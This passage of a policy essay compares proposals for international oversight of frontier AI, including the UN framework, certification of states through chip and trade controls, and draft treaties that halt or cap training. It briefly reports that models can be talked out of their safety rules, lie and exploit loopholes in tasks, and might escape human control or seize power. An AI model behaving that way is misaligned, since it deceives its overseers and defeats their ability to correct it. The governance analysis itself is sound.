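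The signatories addressed three groups, including companies, which they asked for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because the leaders did not say who would compel them. Several of the signatories could compel companies in their own countries, and the EU already does so to some extent.

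They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust. Most of this needs no treaty, and two governments could begin exchanging incident reports next month.

The most far-reaching request is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when a system crosses a capability threshold. Convening states in this way would be new. For example, governments could agree to meet whenever a model could do most of the work of building its successor. Somebody would have to test models for that ability and report the results, and governments would have to attend when called. They might not agree on anything, but meeting before the next model is finished is better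 than meeting after an accident.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the nuclear agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text is much weaker than the comparison suggests. It has no binding force, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Governments would have to negotiate all three, and the thresholds would probably be the hardest because they determine whose models the institution discusses.

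### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres welcomed the Call and made a more specific request two months later. At the end of the summit he and Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted in Barbados on 23 November, he called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do these things alone (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

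Guterres also asked for more openness about both serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Covering near misses in the framework would fill a gap in the European Code of Practice.

Before the summit, Gill had described the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation. Each country would use it to build its own system for testing AI and responding to failures. In his opening speech, Guterres said he did not assume one model for everyone but wanted comparable assessments and common terms, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Letting countries design their own systems makes agreement easier but is hard to reconcile with independent oversight. If no treaty obliges countries to admit overseers, the overseers will see only what governments and companies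 choose to show them.

Gill cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. There are about two dozen low-income countries, so most have no team and might not be able to tell an attack by an AI agent from an ordinary computer fault. The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief that described the value of testing AI in local languages. Models perform worse and can be less safe in many of these languages, and a developer in California is unlikely to find those failures by itself.

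Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to close some of the gap. It would start with pledges of about $3 billion, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, but the hosts' closing statement named no donors. He told the Geneva meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, so the fund would be less than 1% of that. It could pay for many response teams and some shared computing power, which participants at Bridgetown suggested organising by region. But it would not let a poor country test a frontier model as thoroughly as the model's developer can.

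### Speed and staff

The advisory body started work in October 2023, and the first Global Dialogue opened 33 months later. In that time the UN produced evidence and a place to talk, and a treaty would take longer. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call for Control in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* because a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate and the companies can carry on in the meantime. He would rather see the EU and the American government enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

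Supporters can reply that a UN framework wouldn't prevent the EU from enforcing its own law. Spielkamp's remedy also depends on governments that have power over the developers, and most UN members don't. And a framework that isn't a treaty doesn't have to wait for national parliaments to ratify it. These replies are fair, but the scientific panel's speed is weak evidence of how quickly governments could agree, because the panel had to agree on what the evidence showed and governments would have to agree on what their own companies may build.

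Staffing may be a harder problem. An agency that tested frontier models would need a lot of computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. The UN already struggles to pay for its current work. Guterres complained in July that its rules had required it to return unspent money to member states even when they had never paid that money in. The General Assembly had only just agreed to try a different method.

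The UN relies on outside experts. Its network for AI capacity-building has 27 centres in five regions, and the Call for Control envisages evaluators in every region. National institutes could test the models and the UN could compare the results, which would be far cheaper than an inspectorate. The arrangement would depend on the few countries that have both skilled testers and access to the models.

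### Power over companies and states

A UN framework cannot fine OpenAI, because international law mostly binds states. Chesterman explains that a state isn't directly responsible for what a private company does. The state must still take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't harm other countries, and warn them if harm is likely. If an American developer's model attacked a bank in Barbados, the United States might have met its obligations by supervising the developer sensibly and telling Barbados what had happened.

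States could agree to a stricter rule. Under a 1972 convention, a state must pay for damage caused on the ground by a space object launched from its territory, whether or not the state was careless. Chesterman calls this an interesting model. A similar rule for AI would give the governments of countries with frontier developers a strong financial reason to regulate them, without the UN having to inspect anyone, but it would also give those governments an equally strong reason not to sign.

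Either of the two leading AI powers can veto a binding decision by the Security Council, and neither a General Assembly framework nor a convention would bind a state that stayed out. Chesterman regards this weakness as "a feature, not a bug", because stricter laws would have fewer adherents. He has a point, since weak institutions can grow stronger. The nuclear agency's safety standards were not binding either, and governments added firmer treaties after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. But waiting for a comparable AI accident is a much worse plan if people might not recover from it.

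Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had made any commitment at Bridgetown. *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, an agency report carried by HeadTopics, described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the two compete for the lead. It is also American policy to oppose new international structures that might constrain innovation. Both countries have still taken part in the UN's work. Each sponsored one of the Assembly's two AI resolutions in 2024, and the organisers expected a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts to attend Bridgetown.

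Glenn thinks fear could change the two governments' minds. During the Cold War, many people thought nuclear war was inevitable, and shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led to agreements to manage it. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the main limits on their arsenals with each other, so his example may support talks between rivals at least as well as it supports the UN.

If the United States and China stay out, a UN framework could still help other countries share warnings, test the systems they buy and respond to attacks, but it could not stop American or Chinese developers from building a system that nobody can control. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, about eleven months before his framework is due. He has promised to recommend the subject to his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen when the summit closed.

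## The case for common standards enforced by groups of states

A few governments can agree on rules for AI without waiting for the rest of the UN. If they also control access to the customers and chips that developers need, developers elsewhere will have a strong reason to follow the same rules. Countries that stay out usually still want to trade with those that joined. The G7 took a similar approach to money laundering when it created the Financial Action Task Force, which now audits countries far outside the G7.

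### How certification would work

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a proposal called jurisdictional certification, under which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies.

The organisation would begin by setting minimum standards with national regulators. In the authors' example, states would have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, firms that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre could not rent its chips to an unlicensed developer. A cluster of ten thousand chips like the one described earlier would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days, so this threshold looks low now. The authors expected the threshold to change.

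Each state would then put the standards into its own law and supervise its own developers. The organisation would audit each state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and would certify the states that passed.

Certified states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse AI products from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states advanced chips and other supplies that AI developers need.

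Trager and colleagues suggest an optional, stricter rule under which a state would have to impose the trade restrictions itself to be certified. Punishing another country means losing trade, so governments normally prefer to leave it to others. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that the rule could also make the scheme fragile. If one very large market left, other states might drop the restrictions to keep trading with it.

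The organisation would audit governments rather than companies because an international inspector who learned how a frontier model works could pass that knowledge to a rival country. With certification, only the developer's own government needs to inspect the model that closely. But the organisation then has to rely on national regulators, and a government that wants its own developer to win may approve a dangerous model. An audit could probably identify a regulator with no staff or powers, but it might well miss one bad decision by a competent regulator.

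### Lessons from planes, ships and banks

The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground a plane. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short of the international standards, and China and the European Union have related rules. Governments can also act quickly on their own. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had just left the Egyptian resort crashed in the Sinai desert.

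Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and other countries can detain or turn away ships from a state that does badly.

Trager and colleagues take the idea of checking results as well as laws from financial regulation. The Financial Action Task Force judges countries against eleven outcomes, because a country can copy a good law and never use it. They report that the share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether this has reduced money laundering.

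These examples show that countries will change their laws to keep access to a market, but they are weaker evidence that the method would work for AI. A port official can hold a ship, but a model can reach its customers over the internet, and a customs officer can't tell which model wrote a piece of software. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Airlines and regulators also broadly agree on what a safe flight is, while there is no agreed test for a safe frontier model. Trager and colleagues intend their scheme for areas where governments have already agreed on minimum standards, so it would enforce an agreement on safety but not produce one.

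### Why the scheme leaves out military AI

Trager and colleagues confine their scheme to civilian AI for three reasons. First, private companies lead the field, with American firms investing about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the US government about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so they didn't want civilian rules to wait for it. They also hope that civilian rules will make military AI safer, since armed forces use a lot of civilian technology.

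The proposal defines civilian AI as all systems except those built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence. A government could therefore remove a project from the scheme by putting it under the defence ministry. Governments would be most tempted to do this when a developer was close to general superhuman AI, because the system would then have enormous military value. The exemption is reasonable for ordinary AI products, but it could leave out the most dangerous project.

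### Belfield's four institutions

A second plan gives the international body more power over companies and relies more on chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes four institutions that would support one another.

The first is national regulation of large training runs, which would begin by requiring notice to the government and might later require its approval. The second is an International AI Agency, which would align national rules and monitor whether states and companies follow them. It would start with published documents and remote checks, and might eventually inspect data centres. Trager and colleagues propose direct monitoring of companies only as a service to states that ask for it.

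The third institution is the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Belfield takes this idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't accept the nuclear agency's safeguards. A state that lost access to chips could regain it by meeting the standards.

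Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A registry of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies. These chips are about one in 400,000 of those made, so the agreement would hardly affect phones or cars. Because they go out of date within a few years, or even months, a developer that stockpiled them would soon fall behind.

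The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would build frontier AI. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which he notes is notorious for delays and rising costs. He ranks the joint project against private and national ones on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the low rank for feasibility may matter more than the others.

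Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. His plan assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, and he says it would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms became a substitute for compute. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this substitution has begun.

### A developer moves abroad

A hypothetical developer earns $2 billion a year in profit before compliance costs, 80% of it from customers in certified states. Complying with the rules costs $300 million a year in tests, security and delays, so the developer moves to an uncertified state. These figures are invented to show what the decision to move depends on.

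| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from certified states | $1.6 billion | None |
| Profit from other states | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Cost of the rules | $0.3 billion | None |
| Remaining profit | $1.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| New advanced chips | Available | Certified states refuse to sell them |
| Rented computing power | Available | Certified states' data centres refuse |

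The move costs the developer $1.3 billion a year, even before its chips start to age. It would pay only if sales in certified states brought in less than the $300 million saved, or if somebody covered the loss. A government that wanted its own frontier developer might cover it. Belfield expected the largest computing clusters to require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment by 2030, so a subsidy of $1.3 billion would be small by comparison.

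The move could also make sense for a developer that doesn't sell AI but uses its model, for example, to trade shares or design medicines. The import rule would cover the medicines in principle, but an official would have to find out which model had designed them. A developer that published its model's weights would lose nothing from a ban on sales, and people in certified states could still download the model.

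A stockpile of chips would be a more serious problem. Fifty thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would complete about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, 17 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company that has to compete for ten years will eventually need newer chips, but one that thinks it is a single training run away from general superhuman AI might not care. Withholding chips therefore works better against what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules, than against a final training run by a developer that already has the chips.

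The developer might also get more chips illegally. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the amount of smuggling was fairly small. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls alone don't let governments check who uses a chip after its sale, detect its diversion through another country, or stop a banned customer from renting equivalent computing power online. If governments can't reliably detect smuggling, they should be cautious about estimates of how much there is.

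### What exists so far

Governments have already built a small part of what certification would need. Belfield writes that Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU agreed through the Seoul Declaration of 2024 to form a network of public AI safety institutes. The network first met in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

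The institutes can develop common tests and share results. The British and American institutes also agreed to run at least one joint test and to explore exchanging staff. If the members agreed on one way to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, and each put it into national law, they would have a common standard without a treaty. But agreeing on a test is easier than agreeing to block a model that fails it. Developers have agreed to let Britain's institute test models before release, but they have no legal duty to do so.

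Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty middle-power jurisdictions and found that national laws are far from a common minimum. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official texts for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a rule as absent only after a full search, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

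A review of twenty jurisdictions found 101 relevant texts. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined, which suggests that governments broadly agree on what needs attention. But only five had more than one provision in every area. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide rules in force requiring AI providers to assess systemic risks. Elsewhere, such provisions were often voluntary, narrower or not yet law. Of all the risk-assessment provisions, 46% made a public authority responsible for the assessment. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

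The organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would probably certify very few of these twenty jurisdictions if it audited them against their example of a licensing system. The sample isn't random, however, and the researchers built their categories partly from EU law, which helps to explain why the EU does best. They also studied what the texts require, and regulators may do more or less in practice.

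Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has proposed making market access conditional on following agreed principles, which resembles the import half of certification. The EU's AI Act already sets conditions for models sold in Europe, but it applies them to each provider. Under certification, even a careful developer would lose access if its government failed the audit. Macron's proposal would require someone to decide who had broken the principles, and the certifying organisation could do that.

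### Objections from trade law

World Trade Organization rules limit how far a country can discriminate between its trading partners. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions they propose would probably be legal, because the rules allow measures that protect life, health or essential security interests. The rules also encourage countries to base technical requirements on international standards, which the new organisation would supply.

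A restriction may still have to pass a test of necessity. Judges would consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. The scheme's designers are confident about the importance of the aim, but say that the restriction's contribution to it and the availability of a milder measure depend on the design. The last factor could cause trouble, because a safe developer in an uncertified state could argue that importers should test its model instead of banning everything from its country. Supporters could reply that a test at the border can't show how a company protects its weights or what it does with a model before release. This is a good reply, but the legal case is the designers' own, and no court has ruled on it.

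### Objections from poorer states

Certification could punish countries that have no dangerous AI. A poor state might fail the audit because it can't afford a regulator, and its companies could then lose export markets. Belfield expects critics to say that his chip agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides the world between countries allowed to have a dangerous technology and the rest.

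The scheme of Trager and colleagues would give states some help with regulation. The organisation could monitor companies for a state that asked, while the state kept the power to punish them. It could also train regulators. After an audit found safety problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, the aviation body brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train people there. Poorer states would also have seats on the board.

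The wording of the import rule may matter more than any of this. The proposal contains two versions. In the first, every country in a product's supply chain must have a certificate, so a Ghanaian software firm that used a certified American model would lose its foreign customers if Ghana had no certificate. In the second, the AI must only have been trained in a certified state, so the firm could keep them. The second version is much fairer and still puts pressure on frontier developers.

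### Dependence on the states with the chips

The companies that matter most for advanced chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could control most of the supply. But the scheme would therefore be much weaker without the United States, which currently opposes compulsory licensing and new international limits on AI. Belfield's plan already needs revision because it built on an American order requiring developers to report large training runs, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

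The other states could try to start alone. Belfield points out that American allies have chipmakers, skilled researchers and cheap energy, and could threaten to pool them in a project of their own. But he was discussing how allies might persuade the United States to include them, and refusing to supply American developers would be far more hostile than that. Taiwan, which relies on American support against China, would be very unlikely to take part in a refusal.

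They could threaten to close their markets instead, but the threat is less convincing than it is in aviation. A country that bans one unsafe airline still has plenty of others, whereas refusing every frontier model from the United States and China would cut it off from most of the world's best AI, and its own businesses would be the first to complain. Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier developers through their own laws are counterproductive. He thinks they should concentrate on how people use AI.

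Supporters' partial answer is that, as with the EU's Code of Practice, a developer may find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere, even rules its own government would never impose. But Schwab and colleagues cite the objection that a company can sell the same model everywhere and provide the extra paperwork only where the law demands it. In that case, market access would change how developers build models only if the standards required changes to the model itself or to how the company trains and guards it.

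A group that started now would at least have tested standards ready if American policy changed, but its leverage over chips may not last. Ansari warns that a few countries' dominance of chipmaking is coming to an end. Some proposed controls would also need new features inside the chips. According to estimates he cites, these would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

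## The case for a treaty that halts or caps development

A UN framework or a certification scheme would let companies keep building more capable systems as long as they followed the rules. Supporters of a halt think nobody yet knows what rules would make this safe, so they want governments to stop the most advanced development by treaty until somebody does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

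### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from the claim that no one knows how to keep control of a system far more capable than people. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can reliably tell from them why the model made a choice or what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at easier problems, such as preventing users from talking models out of their safety rules and preventing models from lying and exploiting loopholes in their tasks.

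Few people dispute that this is true today, and Yoshua Bengio said much the same when he presented the UN panel's report. But critics deny that it will stay true for long enough to matter. Anthropic, for example, has a team that hopes to use AI to do the research on controlling more advanced AI. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and that a stronger one might not be trustworthy. METR's finding that AI is improving fastest at work a computer can check gives their reply some support, because nobody can write an automatic check for whether a superhuman system will stay under control.

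The next premise is that one failure could be irreversible. Engineers made flying safe partly by investigating crashes, but if an AI system permanently took power from people, nobody could investigate. Critics expect smaller failures to come first and give people time to build defences. Scher and colleagues think some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, will always be cheaper than the defence against them. They call it "overwhelmingly likely" that AI will produce at least one technology that allows such an attack, but they give limited support for this claim.

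Supporters of a halt also say that guidelines assume a safe way to build these systems exists. This is only partly true, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. If a cautious outsider judged whether the risks were low enough, that promise alone might halt development. But the companies judge this themselves, so much of the disagreement is about who decides and who bears the burden of proof.

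These premises justify stopping development only if a halt is possible and less dangerous than carrying on. Many people who accept the danger reject the argument at this step. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but were worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

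People also disagree about how likely the disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, but a much lower one might still justify a halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the American nuclear regulator's goal for new reactors is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

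### The draft halt agreement

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a definition much like the extra test in the Sanders and Casar bill. It treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to test whether a system meets the definition.

It limits training by compute:

- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² operations.
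- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer needs permission.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Developers may add at most 10²³ operations of further training to a model that already exists.

The ban begins at 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so nobody could legally train its equal from scratch. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the limit. People could keep using them, partly because no government could take back the open-weight ones.

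To get permission, a developer would give a new international technical body supervised access to its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list, since an unfamiliar one would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

The chip rules make these limits enforceable. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could evade the permission rule but would need years to break the ban. Owners could keep their data centres, but they would have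 to switch the chips off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were being used for. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

The research limits are the most unusual part. Members would have to restrict work on:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper to train
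- ways of training a model across many unmonitored sites
- better designs for AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them

Members would have to ban anyone from funding, publishing or teaching research that the technical body prohibits outright. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because the compute needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a legal training run of just under 10²⁴ operations would produce an AI as capable as one that now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

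A council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could also amend the agreement for everyone, so other countries might be bound by rules they had never accepted. Supporters of a UN framework would rightly object that this gives most of the world very little say. Scher and colleagues defend it by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly.

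Members would first impose sanctions and visa bans on a country that broke the rules or never joined. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb the data centre, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could hardly condemn an attack by one of its members.

The draft already needs updating. It controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models, because in August 2025 it was not clear that those models could help much in building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control its use too, by more invasive means. That possibility looks much less hypothetical after METR's findings at Anthropic. The research ban would formally cover automated AI development, but inspectors would enforce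 it partly by interviewing researchers, and interviews won't show what a model has been doing on a company's servers.

The draft's designers concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they describe steps by which governments might reach it. The early steps include a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, secure lines between officials, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that followed the September 2026 summit resembles one of these steps, though nothing suggests that either government sees it as a step toward a halt.

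### A treaty that stops only the models that fail

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let development continue until a model failed an audit. Public AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member state would have to make sure the developer paused.

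The treaty would ideally cover military models too, which would close the largest gap in the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. Unlike several other proposals, the treaty has no exemption for a joint international laboratory. One of those proposals would let such a laboratory exceed 10²³ operations but would ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the compute threshold. The proposals they reviewed put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range that suggests nobody knows how much computation makes a system dangerous.

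The audits are a bigger difficulty. Britain's institute has said its tests can't certify a system as safe. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is probably harmless in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. The outcome of an audit therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues put it on the developer by saying that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. If the institutes applied this standard strictly, and if nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, no such system could pass and the treaty would amount to a halt. If they applied it loosely, the treaty would amount to ordinary licensing.

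This ambiguity could help negotiations, because governments that disagree about the danger could sign the same text. But they would probably argue about the danger again when the first important model came up for audit.

### A pause button for compute

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments temporarily stop all training above a threshold. The proposal does not use tests of dangerous abilities as the trigger, because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of.

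Some controls would be built into the chips, which might stop after a set number of operations, need a licence to keep working, or be unable to connect to more than a few others. A global registry would record where chips went, and sellers would have to check who was buying computing power. Export controls and production quotas would limit the total supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a pause would probably collapse without all three kinds of control.

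They also suggest that an expert panel could lower the threshold when a new model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests with less compute. This is more principled than guessing, but the threshold would always be a little behind, because the panel could react only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

For now, governments could pause training only by ordering data centres to stop and sending someone to check, because there is no switch yet that would do it directly. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the hardware isn't ready, and Ansari cites a finding that there are no working prototypes of controls inside the chips. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counter for finding faults, and people can access it through the chip's software.

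### Red lines and public appeals

A capability red line would ban an AI system based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. Finke's examples include AI that can copy itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks of a certain severity on its own. Such a rule would not go out of date as training became cheaper. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Developers may discover that they have crossed a red line only after the model exists and somebody could steal it.

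In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits of this kind and put them into effect by the end of 2026. By early December 2026 governments had agreed on none, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The Call for Control set no thresholds, and António Guterres's framework is not due until November 2027.

A statement published in October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people including researchers and public figures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would be lifted only if the public strongly supported lifting it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". The statement doesn't say who would judge the scientific consensus or enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to show what such a ban could look like in practice.

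Sanders and Casar took the idea to the US Congress in 2026. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, an American ban alone would achieve little. They also think that if the United States and China both halted, a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the halt worldwide.

### How the aim determines the end

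Most proposals describe how a limit would begin in far more detail than how it would end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none specified what the treaty would have to achieve before it ended. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

When a limit on AI development should end depends on why governments imposed it. If they feared losing control of AI, they should lift the limit when researchers can show that they know how to keep control. If they feared that terrorists would misuse AI, they should wait for safeguards that withstand determined attackers. If they feared mass unemployment, they would need economic plans more than better AI. Governments could sign the same treaty for different reasons and discover years later that they disagree about whether it has achieved its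 purpose.

Finke graded several possible conditions for relaxing a limit. Accuracy means how well the condition tracks the real danger.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
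| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but the trade-off is real. Progress in safety is what matters, but it is hard to write into a treaty. A date is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether AI is safe. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limit based on the first result would have done so too soon.

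Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering loss of control, misuse and damage to society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

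The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers have had years of success in solving control problems, among other conditions. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

The effect of disagreement between governments may matter more than the conditions themselves. Under Finke's plan, a government could probably end the limit after five years by refusing to extend it, whereas under the draft, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely by refusing to lift it. Anyone who thinks a single failure could be irreversible should prefer the draft's rule, but governments would find a treaty with that rule much harder to sign.

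### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI. People could keep using today's models, and developers could build specialised systems for medicine or transport. But a more capable general model might have found a treatment that a specialised one would miss, and some patients would die waiting. The reply is that governments could still resume development after a ten-year delay, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good reply if the danger is even moderately likely, but if it is very unlikely, a halt of several decades would be an enormous loss.

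AI development could also surge when a halt ends. Finke points out that developers who expected a limit to expire would use the time before then to prepare. They could buy chips, collect data and save up ideas, then make years of progress in months. Raising the limit in small steps would help. The draft would also let the council cap chip production, and its research ban would leave developers with fewer new ideas to exploit. A treaty that capped only compute would offer much less protection, because methods would keep improving throughout the halt.

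But the research ban has its own drawbacks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview some of these people, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. There are precedents for restricting research. Since 1946 American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. In 1975 biologists agreed on voluntary limits for a few dangerous genetic experiments, but this ban would go further and end many researchers' current careers.

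Such powers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. This reply assumes that somebody could control it, but in their main argument they say nobody knows how. The reply is better as an answer to people who expect the control problem to be solved than as another reason to fear failure.

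The remaining objection is that a halt rewards cheating, because even a slow secret project could take the lead if everyone else stops. Supporters answer that cheating would gain nothing, since a superintelligence that nobody can control would destroy the cheat too. Governments that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but the rest would see a chance to dominate the world, so they would need the most policing.

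Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but concede that a few researchers trying a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. They also accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

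## The case for national regulation and talks between rivals

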